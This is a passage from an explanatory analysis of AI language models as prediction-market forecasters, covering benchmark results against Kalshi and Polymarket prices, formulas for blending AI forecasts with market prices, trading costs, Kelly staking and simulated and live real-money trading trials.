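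Often, another search service had found the missing fact, or the language model had never written a query for it. In other cases, the information was in sales trackers or data dashboards that ordinary web search doesn't cover. For one album, every search service returned forecasts of first-week sales of at most 46,000 copies. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Presumably some traders were following sales figures directly.

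The models also misread evidence they had found. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of the models had read about the limits and still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market price implied 6%. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates, the models carried notes about falling inflation from one forecast to the next and lowered their probability of an increase, while the market's probability rose.

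The three-to-one ratio may be unreliable, because a judge who knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems decisive in hindsight, and Gemini was judging its own forecasts among others. Still, the models beat the market when the search results contained the answer. In one case, reviews had already put a product's average score above 90, the threshold in the question. The models raised their probabilities sharply at the next step, while the market stayed below 50%.

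### Blending and trading on ForecastGym

Combining the models' forecasts with the market price did not improve on the price alone, which had a Brier score of 0.176. The average of the four models' forecasts scored 0.219. A blend of that average and the price scored 0.189 with a weight of 0.5 on the models, and 0.179 with a weight of 0.2. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so we can estimate from these figures that the best weight on the models was about zero.

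Over all the forecasts, not just the last ones, the blend with a weight of 0.2 scored within 0.001 of the price. With 144 questions, a difference that small could easily reverse in another sample. The result is evidence against a large benefit from blending these models with the price, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

Tao and colleagues also simulated trading. Under their first rule, they bet one dollar on the model's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points, and deducted Kalshi's fee and half the spread. Bets held to settlement lost between 4 and 6 cents per dollar, depending on the model. The margin of error was about 25 cents either way, too wide to show whether the strategy loses money or makes it.

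Selling at the next step, usually two days later, gave a clearer result. It lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Part of the loss came from the cost of trading twice, but prices also tended to move further from the model's forecast after the purchase, as one would expect if traders were better informed than the model.

In another simulation, Gemini saw the market price and chose when to trade. Seeing the price typically halved the gap between its forecast and the market's. This improved its Brier score by 0.018 but left it 0.010 worse than the price, and its trades lost about 5 cents per dollar, again with a wide margin of error. Like the institute's models on ForecastBench, Gemini would have been more accurate if it had repeated the price.

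### What ForecastGym did not test

ForecastGym provides little evidence about the strongest AI forecasters because it did not include the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Some of these came out after the questions had settled. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model tested, scored best, but its lead over the next three was within the margin of error.

The models' restricted access to information is probably a bigger limitation. They couldn't choose their own searches, open full web pages or consult a data dashboard, and they saw results from only one search service at a time. Systems such as Cassi's and the AIA Forecaster, by contrast, write their own queries. If missing information explains most of the gap, better searching might close more of it than a better model would.

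The test itself provides some evidence for this. Changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four main models differed by only 0.027. However, most of the difference between search services comes from one weak service, Serper, and the other three were about equally good. Metaculus likewise found no clearly best search service in its own tests. Combining several services seems more promising than looking for the best one, because any two of them returned largely different pages for the same question. Tao and colleagues did not try combining them.

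The sample was also small and narrow. It covers two weeks, and 109 of the 150 questions were about sport and culture.

### Prophet Arena

Researchers at the University of Chicago run Prophet Arena, which gives language models news about open Kalshi events and asks for probabilities that can be compared with the market price. By October 2025, it had covered 1,367 events, 81% of them in sport. The market had a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.189 for Grok 4, according to *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Paper Notes' online summary of the project's paper.

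GPT-5's lead of 0.003 is too small to mean much. If its forecasts typically differed from the price by 15 percentage points, luck alone would move the average difference in score by 0.003 or 0.004. The near-tie fits ForecastGym's result for sport, and one would expect a larger gap on questions with more politics, business and culture.

More recent claims about Prophet Arena mostly concern rankings among AI models. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting*, a company page about its own product, reports that its Foresight V3 model ranks first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. This is impressive for a model the company describes as 10 to 100 times smaller than its competitors. But the top-ranked model could still be less accurate than Kalshi's price.

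### Metaculus tournaments

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, developers' AI bots compete against a team of ten human "Pros" whom Metaculus selects for their past accuracy. The Pros can read and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them, so a bot can't get close to the Pros' results by copying them. A bot's web search might still find a market price on a similar question.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pro team gave it. The overall score is the average across questions, and the last column of the table shows it in a more familiar form.

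| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In the newest results, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026), the difference between the Pros and the bots was far from statistically significant. It wasn't significant in spring either. Metaculus reported that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring tournament, but the bots won by larger margins when they did win. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no questions, though these groups were too small to draw much from.

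Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. When Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team, their errors partly cancel out, so the team does better than its members. Adding weaker bots removes this benefit, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

Metaculus also tests ordinary language models with a simple prompt and compares them with its community forecast, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In May 2026 the best of these models were approaching the community forecast's accuracy but were far behind the Pros, according to Astral Codex Ten. Tournament bots do better than these models because their developers add more research and combine several forecasts.

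In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete against anyone who chooses to enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026 a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI forecasters held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. The standings were not final, and with many entrants the leader was probably lucky as well as skilled. Beating the individuals in a tournament is also easier than beating their combined forecast. Metaculus's community forecast, which combines its users' forecasts, has finished in the top ten of the site's overall ranking in every two-year period since 2016, ahead of nearly all of those users.

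## What an AI forecast adds when combined with the price

Combining an AI forecast with the market price can be more accurate than the price alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the market. Their errors can partly cancel out, as individual errors do in Metaculus's community forecast. Whether the combination is more accurate depends on how much less accurate the AI is and how much its forecasts differ from the price.

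### The best blend weight

Let P be the AI forecaster's Brier score, Q the market's, and D the average squared difference between their probabilities. A blend gives weight w to the AI forecast and 1 − w to the price. Its Brier score is

wP + (1 − w)Q − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores, and the last is the reduction due to disagreement. The formula holds exactly on every question, whatever the outcome. Krogh and Vedelsby published the equal-weight version in 1994, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*.

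The blend's score is lowest where its slope, P − Q − (1 − 2w)D, equals zero. Solving for w gives the best blend weight:

w = 1/2 + (Q − P)/(2D).

Substituting this into the first formula shows that the blend improves on the price by w²D. The AI forecast helps whenever P − Q is smaller than D, because the weight is then positive.

In the earlier example, the contract trades at 40 cents, the forecast is 50% and the true chance is 43%. P is 0.250, Q is 0.246 and D is 0.01, so the best weight on the forecast is 0.3. The blend is then 43%, which matches the true chance and improves on the price's expected score by 0.0009.

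The weight also measures how much of the AI's disagreement with the price is justified. At a weight of 0.3, an AI forecast ten points above the price justifies raising the probability three points above the price. If the AI forecast is the price plus random errors, P exceeds Q by exactly D and the best weight is zero.

### The AIA Forecaster on liquid markets

The investment firm Bridgewater developed the AIA Forecaster, whose general method the first section described. OpenAI's o3 model researches each question ten times and makes a forecast each time. The system uses the average of the ten forecasts unless the supervisor is highly confident in its own revised answer. It then multiplies the log-odds of the result by about 1.73, which moves the forecast further from 50%.

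Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 markets in politics, economics, finance and technology that settled between April 2 and May 23, 2025. They left out markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. The system forecast each market on five dates, the last of them one day before the market ended, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The researchers also tested it on a smaller, easier set, the 76 market questions in an early round of ForecastBench.

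| | Liquid markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecaster's Brier score (P) | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market's Brier score (Q) | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Best weight on the AI forecast | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for that weight | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| Blend's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |

On the liquid markets, the AI forecaster was less accurate than the price, but the blend was more accurate than either. The figures imply that D was about 0.045, so the forecaster typically disagreed with the price by about 21 percentage points. The formula gives an improvement of 0.33² × 0.045, or 0.005, and a blended score of 0.106, which matches the published score. The blend's skill score against the market is about +0.04.

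The interval for the weight is about as wide as 322 independent questions would produce, so it seems to account for the five forecasts on each market sharing an outcome. But the improvement is much less certain than the weight, because it depends on the weight squared. With the same D, a weight of 0.12 would improve the score by 0.0006, and a weight of 0.47 would improve it by 0.010.

On the ForecastBench questions, adding the price to the AI forecast made the forecast slightly less accurate. The price may still have been useful, because the AI forecaster had probably used it already. In a separate comparison on these questions, the system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it (lower is better).

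### How much leakage would explain the gain

The liquid markets had all settled before the test, so leaked outcomes could have produced the improvement. OpenAI's o3 could not have memorised the outcomes because its training data ended before 2025, but it might have found them through search.

Alur and colleagues had a language model check search results for information from after the forecast date, and reviewed 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that 1.65% of results leaked such information. Dropping every suspicious response barely changed the system's score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. These checks covered ForecastBench, not the liquid markets. On the liquid markets, another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, appeared to beat the price with a score of 0.108, but the researchers then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

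By a rough calculation, leakage alone could produce this result only if the AI knew the outcome in about 13% of its forecasts, assuming its other disagreements with the price were pure noise. The AI's disagreement with the price, multiplied by the price's error, averages wD over all forecasts, which is about 0.015 here. When the AI knows the outcome, this product equals the price's squared error, which averages 0.111. A share of 13% is much more than the checks on ForecastBench suggest, though not impossible given what happened with gpt-oss-120b.

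A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. The system forecast open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of them closed within days. On these it scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the market. The sample is too small to show which was better, but the system showed no sign of doing worse when it couldn't look up the answer. On the markets that were still open, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the prices was 0.052, close to the 0.045 implied by the earlier test.

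### Two tests that found almost nothing

The formula also explains why ForecastGym's blends did not beat the price. Tao and colleagues' published scores imply a D of 0.034 for the final forecasts, smaller than the gap of 0.043 between P and Q. Over all the forecasts, D was about 0.026 and the gap was 0.025. The models typically disagreed with the price by 16 percentage points or more, and these disagreements were no more informative than random errors.

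A much larger preprint, Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from 370,972 forecasts in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. For each model, it fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the model's forecast and measures how much the fit improves. It scores the fit by the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to what happened.

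After a correction for overfitting, the average improvement was 0.0012, which is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 50% to 50.06%. The improvement did not grow between 2024 and 2026, although the models advanced from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and its successors. For superforecasters, the improvement on the same measure was 0.091, which is like going from 50% to 54.8%. The AIA Forecaster's gain on liquid markets, roughly converted to this measure, was 0.01 to 0.02, well above the average model's but far below the superforecasters'.

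The superforecasters' figure shows that adding information to these prices was possible, but it comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round. The models' forecasts added nothing on the same questions. This is more striking because the "market" here also includes ForecastBench's play-money prices and crowd forecasts, which are probably easier to improve than Polymarket's prices.

### Why the results differ

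Search is the most convincing explanation. The Vaticinus preprint mostly covers the Forecasting Research Institute's own plain models, and ForecastGym's models couldn't choose their own searches. The AIA Forecaster chose its own searches, followed up on what it found and could use Bridgewater's collection of news. In the live test, turning search off worsened its score from 0.100 to 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

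Vaticinus Research also looked at systems that outside teams entered in ForecastBench, many of which do their own research. These systems added 0.0040 on average, over three times as much as the plain models. But the average falls almost to zero without the best round, and some of the systems may have found prices or answers on the live web.

Averaging more runs helps only slightly. On ForecastBench, averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster improved its score from 0.118 to 0.114. If a single run on the liquid markets were worse by the same amount, the extra noise would add 0.004 to both P and D. The best weight would fall from 0.33 to 0.30, and the improvement from combining would fall from 0.0049 to 0.0045. Averaging removes noise but can't add information to disagreements that have none, as seems to have been the case in ForecastGym.

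Combining forecasts from different models is more promising than combining repeated forecasts from one model. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 would have hurt it most because Grok 4's forecasts differed more from the others', even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is more believable than the size of the gains.

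The choice of markets could also explain part of the difference. Most of ForecastGym's questions were about sport and culture, whereas Alur and colleagues excluded sport and included politics. Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%, and the AIA Forecaster is designed to move its own probabilities away from 50%. Suppose contracts priced at 70 cents pay off 80% of the time, and an AI forecaster gives them all a 90% chance. The best weight for the AI forecast is 0.5, even though it adds only a correction that anyone could make by applying a formula to the price.

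Alur and colleagues don't report whether their blend beats a recalibrated price. Le estimates that recalibration would improve Kalshi's political prices by 0.024, several times the gain from blending, though that estimate relies on hindsight. The method in the Vaticinus preprint largely avoids this problem because it adjusts the price before adding the AI forecast, which may be one reason its gain is smaller.

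### Words spoken in earnings calls

Kalshi also lists contracts on whether a company will say a particular word during its next earnings call, when executives discuss results with investors. Language models could plausibly do well on these contracts, because the previous call's transcript is public and companies tend to repeat themselves. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 of these markets, using information from a week before each call.

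| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no documents | 0.264 |
| With news | 0.237 |
| With the previous transcript | 0.204 |
| With both | 0.199 |
| With both, and the price mentioned | 0.167 |
| With both, and instructions to start from the price | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.1402 |
| Blend of the last two, 70% on the price | 0.1392 |

The documents helped a lot, but the blend improved on the price by only 0.001. The published scores imply a D of about 0.014 and a best weight of about 0.27 on GPT-5.1, close to the 0.3 that Kim and colleagues used. The paper gives no margin of error, but a gain of this size is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be luck. At one point the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, which differs from the score it gives elsewhere by more than the gain. One of its authors works at Kalshi.

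The model and the market were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases. When the price was between 50 and 70 cents, the model was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases. At other prices, it was closer in only 6 of 32. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model helps most when the market is unsure, but 22 out of 38 is weak evidence for that.

### When the AI sees the price

In the earnings-call test, giving GPT-5.1 the market price improved its score far more than giving it news did. One would expect this even if the model had no information that traders lacked, because any forecaster less accurate than the market can improve by moving its forecasts toward the market price.

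The table below shows what happens when two forecasters see the price and halve their disagreement with it. Both start with a D of 0.045, and the market scores 0.111. One forecaster's disagreements are pure noise. The other resembles the AIA Forecaster on liquid markets, with a best weight of 0.33.

| | Price hidden | Price shown, disagreement halved | Best blend with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
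| Knows nothing new | 0.155 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Knows something new | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

The first forecaster's score improves by 0.033 when it moves its forecasts halfway to the price. Anyone who saw only the new score might think the forecaster was nearly as good as the market and had useful opinions of its own, but it adds nothing to the price in the best blend. Halving the disagreement with the price doesn't change the best blend, because the fitted weight doubles to compensate.

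Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of tests that differed only in whether the model saw the price. Seeing the price typically brought forecasts 7.7 percentage points closer to it and improved the Brier score by 0.033. In both versions, the forecasts added almost no information beyond what was already in the price.

Hiding the price is therefore the better way to test what an AI forecaster knows, unless the tester also fits a blend of the forecast and the price. In actual use, seeing the price can help the AI. An unexpectedly high price, for example, may prompt it to search for news it has missed. But the AI may not give the price enough weight. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, o3 without search scored 0.103 when it saw the price, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price.

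A separate calculation can weight the forecast and the price instead. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and Tuminauskaite, 2024) found that showing two models the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. Both models are now old, but the newer GPT-5.1 also did better when Kim and colleagues blended its forecast with the price afterwards.

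### Fitting the weight on other questions

If the AI forecast's weight in a blend is chosen to minimise the Brier score on a set of questions, the blend can't score worse than the price on those questions, because the weight could be zero. Even a useless forecaster will therefore tend to look helpful. With N independent questions and a market Brier score of Q, a forecaster whose disagreements with the price are pure noise will appear to improve the score by about Q/N on average, or half that if the weight can't be negative. For 100 questions and a market score of 0.111, Q/N is 0.0011, as large as the gain in the earnings-call study. On new questions, a blend with the same weight would on average score worse than the price.

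Alur and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out one forecast at a time, fitting the weight on the rest and scoring the blend on the one left out. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, a blend fitted and scored on all of them could not have done worse than the AI forecaster's 0.075, but the leave-one-out score was 0.079. On the liquid markets, the weight is still fitted on the other four forecasts for the same market, which share the left-out forecast's outcome. This matters little when there is only one weight to fit, but leaving out whole markets would be safer.

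The most realistic test is to fit the blend weight on past questions and apply it to later ones. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, used a regression to combine Polymarket prices with several models' forecasts. The combination matched the market's accuracy in some cases but failed under more realistic conditions. A regression with a separate coefficient for each model can fit noise more easily than a single blend weight can.

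A weight that works for one subject may also be wrong for another. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) tested blends of prediction-market prices for US flu with the FluSight ensemble, which combines specialised flu forecasts. The blend with the best Brier score gave the market prices no weight.

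## Turning a better forecast into profit

If blending an AI forecast with the market price is more accurate than using the price alone, trading on the forecast can make money before costs. How much a trader keeps depends on how they size their bets, what each trade costs and how much they can buy before the price moves.

### Accuracy plus disagreement

Suppose a contract trades at price q and the AI forecaster gives probability p. A trader buys 2(p − q) Yes contracts, or sells them if that number is negative. Each contract bought gains y − q, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying out gives

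2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)².

The left side is the trader's profit. On the right, the first two terms are the market's Brier score minus the AI's, and the last is the squared disagreement. In the previous section's notation, the average profit per market is Q − P + D. The factor of 2 only sets the scale, so a trader who buys 200(p − q) contracts makes 100 times as much.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* proves a general version of this result for every scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Each scoring rule has a matching rule for how much to bet. If the forecaster follows it, the expected profit equals their advantage in accuracy plus a disagreement term, minus the cost of moving the price. With an automated market maker, the disagreement term and the cost cancel exactly, so the expected profit equals the advantage in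 accuracy.

Before costs, the profit equals 2wD, where w is the AI forecast's weight in the best blend. Both the profit and w are positive whenever P − Q is smaller than D. The AIA Forecaster's best weight on liquid markets was 0.33, and it typically disagreed with the price by 21 percentage points. This implies an edge of about 7 cents per contract at that disagreement, calculated from past prices rather than actual trades. ForecastGym's models had a best weight of about zero, so they had no expected profit to cover trading costs.

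### When accuracy and profit come apart

A forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still profit. In the paper's example, a contract trades at 50 cents, the forecaster puts the chance at 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, but buying the contract gains 10 cents on average.

The reverse can happen when an event has more than two outcomes. In another example, the market gives three outcomes chances of 10%, 89% and 1%, the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is closer because it is less confident in the second outcome. If it bets only where it sees the largest edge, it buys the first outcome at 10 cents. That contract pays off 5% of the time, so the forecaster loses half its stake on average. If it instead bet on all three outcomes,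 in proportion to how far it disagreed with the market on each, it would make a profit on average, mainly by betting against the second outcome.

Bad bet sizing can also make an accurate forecaster lose money on ordinary yes-or-no contracts. Suppose nine contracts trade at 50 cents. On eight of them, the forecaster gives 52% and the true chance is 48%. On the ninth, it gives 60% and is exactly right. Overall, it is slightly more accurate than the market. On average, buying ten of each contract loses $1.60 on the first eight and gains $1 on the ninth, for a net loss of 60 cents. Buying in proportion to the forecaster's disagreement with the market, with four of each of the first eight and 20 of the ninth, loses 64 cents and gains $2, for a net gain of $1.36.

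The paper also proves that only this staking rule, or one essentially the same, guarantees an expected profit, before costs, to every forecaster who is more accurate than the price. But the rule loses a lot of money for a forecaster whose largest disagreements with the price are its worst mistakes.

### One trade after costs

Suppose the lowest offer to sell a contract is 41 cents and the highest offer to buy it is 39, so the midpoint is 40. If the AI forecaster gives 50% and its blend weight is one third, the best estimate of the true chance is 43.3%, an edge of 3.3 cents over the midpoint. Buying at 41 reduces that edge by 1 cent, and Kalshi's fee for takers reduces it by another 1.7 cents, leaving about 0.6 cents.

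Kalshi's fee per contract is 7% of the price times one minus the price, according to NexusFi, a website for traders. Worked examples from 0xinsider, which match Kalshi's schedule of February 5, 2026, fit this formula, with fees of $1.47 for 100 contracts at 30 cents and $1.75 at 50 cents. A comparison of exchanges by InGame (2026), last checked on September 1, also describes Kalshi as most expensive between 30 and 70 cents. Oddpool reports that Kalshi charges half the usual rate on contracts about the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices, and nothing on a few others. Polymarket charged no fees for most of its history but introduced them across many categories on March 30, 2026. InGame still rates it the cheapest regulated exchange for most trade sizes.

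The table shows the cost of buying at different prices on Kalshi with a two-cent spread. The last column gives how far the AI forecast must be from the price for a purchase to break even if the forecast's blend weight is one third.

| Price | Fee | Fee plus half the spread | Cost as a share of the price | Disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 16% | 5 points |
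| 40 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.7 cents | 7% | 8 points |
| 50 cents | 1.8 cents | 2.8 cents | 6% | 8 points |
| 90 cents | 0.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 2% | 5 points |

Buying the 40-cent contract on an AI forecast of 45% would therefore lose about a cent, even though 45% is above the total cost of buying. The result also depends heavily on the weight. Trading on the 50% forecast makes money only if the forecast's weight is above 0.27, and the 95% interval for the AIA Forecaster's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47.

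Rounding makes fees proportionally higher on very small orders. The fee on a single 40-cent contract rounds up to 2 cents, which takes half the remaining profit.

A trader can avoid most of these costs by posting an offer and waiting. Someone who buys at 39 cents this way keeps an edge of 4.3 cents, or 3.9 cents where Kalshi charges makers (traders who post offers), since makers pay a quarter of the takers' rate. In August 2026, Kalshi extended maker fees to parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, according to *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026). However, the offer may never be filled, and it is most likely to be filled just after news has made the contract worth less.

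Even if the 0.6-cent edge is real, it is very hard to detect. Each trade wins or loses roughly 50 cents, so the trader would need about 25,000 independent trades like this one for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero. Larger edges take far fewer trades to confirm, but most trials of AI traders are too small to detect a modest edge.

### How much to bet

The Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, is the best-known staking rule. It makes a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a contract that costs c in total and has a true chance t of paying out, the stake is (t − c)/(1 − c) of the bankroll. The formula assumes that the trader knows t.

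In the trade above, the total cost is 42.7 cents and the best estimate is 43.3%, so the right stake is about 1.1% of the bankroll. A trader who put the AI's 50% into the formula would stake 12.8%. Betting more than about twice the Kelly amount makes a bankroll shrink over time, even if every bet has a positive expected profit, because each loss leaves less money for later wins to multiply. Many traders allow for errors in their probabilities by staking a quarter of the Kelly amount. Here that would be 3.2%, still nearly three times the right stake. Blending the forecast with the price before calculating the stake deals with these errors more directly.

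### Simulated trading

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* also tested its staking rule on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. The forecasts came from 18 entries, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The table splits the returns of six entries, as a percentage of the money staked, into the two terms of the formula.

| Entry | From the accuracy gap | From disagreement | Return |
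|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best prompt) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (best prompt) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the price but made money, like the forecaster who gave 90%. Ten of the 18 entries had positive returns, and six of those returns were statistically significant. In an older set of 12 models, ten lost between 4% and 13%, even with the best of three staking rules.

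Returns depended heavily on the size of each bet. Claude Fable 5 would have returned only about 2% if it had staked the same amount on every market. With the full Kelly criterion, it would have lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained over 1,200%. Such extreme results mostly reflect luck on a few very large bets.

These returns are much better than ForecastGym's, and five entries were significantly more accurate than the price, whereas no entry on ForecastBench was after correcting for the number of tests. But the simulation assumed that bets would not move prices, and some of the profit came from prices at which a trader could probably have bought very little. In January 2026, for example, Kalshi's prices implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month. Gemini 3 gave 22%, based on reports that less than half an inch had fallen by January 23 and at most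 another 0.8 inches was expected. Its reasoning also included the fact that "more than three inches" had a higher price than "more than two", even though any month with more than three inches also has more than two. Buying No at 5 cents returned 1,900%, but prices that wrong so close to settlement usually occur in markets where hardly anyone is trading.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated each purchase against a saved copy of Polymarket's order book, using 36,165 predictions collected from seven models in one week of February 2026. The models could skip markets, and their stakes depended on their stated confidence. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash returned 6.2%, while the other five models lost between 9% and 25%.

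Gemini 3 Flash picked the right side 75% of the time, compared with 62% for MiMo, but earned less. Being right 75% of the time loses money if the contracts cost 80 cents each. Neither profit is strong evidence of skill, because a few bets on unlikely events returned over 1,000% each. MiMo's average return per trade was about 0.02 times the standard deviation of its returns. Even if MiMo had traded all 5,097 markets in the test, that average would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero.

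### Why proportional stakes did worst for Raven-Agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, compared five staking rules on the same forecasts. Their program, Raven-Agent, had traded on Polymarket and recorded its forecasts and the market prices at the time. They applied the rules to 58 of its recorded decisions to buy, some of which had not led to real trades. They used the market price on a fixed date to value contracts that hadn't settled.

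| Rule | Trades | Money staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every trade | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Dollars in proportion to the disagreement | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the disagreement exceeded 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 after Raven-Agent's own filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly after the same filters | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts' Brier score on settled contracts was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The proportional rule put the most money on the largest disagreements, which were often confident mistakes.

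Such a disagreement can arise because the program's information is out of date, as was probably the case for one of its recommendations. On March 20, 2026, it gave an 18% chance that crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month, while Polymarket's price implied 65%. The program's forecast relied on sources that put oil only above $70. But if traders thought a rise to $100 within 11 days was likely, oil was probably close to that price already. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the bankroll on No.

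The proportional rule here also differs from the one in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, which sets the number of contracts rather than dollars. For the same disagreement, a rule that sets dollars buys eight times as many contracts at 10 cents as at 80 cents. So the result doesn't contradict the theorem, which in any case gives no guarantee for a forecaster this inaccurate.

Quarter Kelly also stakes more when the disagreement is larger, so its profit is a little surprising. Unlike the proportional rule, it stakes more on expensive contracts, and Raven-Agent also capped its stakes and dropped 16 of the 58 trades. Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0% for quarter Kelly's return, but they treat the remaining 42 trades as independent. On a larger set of 132 trades, with $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval of −4.5% to 16.1%. I expect better forecasts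 would help Raven-Agent more than better staking would.

Training a model to be right more often doesn't necessarily make it more profitable. Wang and colleagues describe work by Jang and colleagues in which such training raised accuracy but lowered trading returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. A model can become more accurate just by picking favourites, whose chances the price already reflects.

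### Trading with real money

All six AI models lost money in the largest live trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each model started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in 29 series of markets. They made 2,916 trades in total, and their losses ranged from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

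Frequent trading probably explains part of the losses. Spreads were often 2 to 5 cents. With a three-cent spread, buying a contract priced around 50 cents and selling it immediately loses 6.5 cents including both fees, or about 13% of the purchase price. When the models closed a position early, they made a profit only 19% to 32% of the time. They also chose their own stakes, up to 15% of the account on any one market.

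The same models lost only 1.1% on average in a month on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the markets. But they traded much less there, and one didn't trade at all, so they may have lost less only because they risked less money. All six models are now old, and although Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer ones without real money, three days of results are too few to learn from.

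*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports a much smaller trial with a much better result. Researchers, most at the University of Chicago and one at Kalshi, gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, their program compared new forecasts with current prices and adjusted its holdings in proportion to the difference. It avoided contracts on what people would say and stopped trading three hours before an event. Of its 396 orders, 236 were filled, across 129 markets. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after paying $26.31 in fees on 2,657 contracts, or about a cent each.

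Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The Sharpe ratio was 3.35, and the paper gives a 90% interval of 0.90 to 6.12. But by the usual formula, a ratio of 3.35 over 26 days means the average daily return was only about 0.9 standard errors above zero. The pilot shows that the method can work with real spreads and fees, but it is weak evidence that the profit would continue.

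The individual trades are more informative about where an edge might come from. In late March 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would stand above 415 million barrels on April 1. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but the government had announced a large release, so the price of a Yes contract fell to 12 cents. Gemini 3 worked out that the official count took place at 7 a.m. on Fridays and that the government had awarded the first contracts only that Friday, so the next report would still show the old level. The program bought 81 Yes contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75. Anyone could have found these facts, but few people would do the research for such a small profit.

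Raven-Agent's live account had also made money, $53.92 from 20 predictions, though it still held $251 in open positions.

### What the startups report

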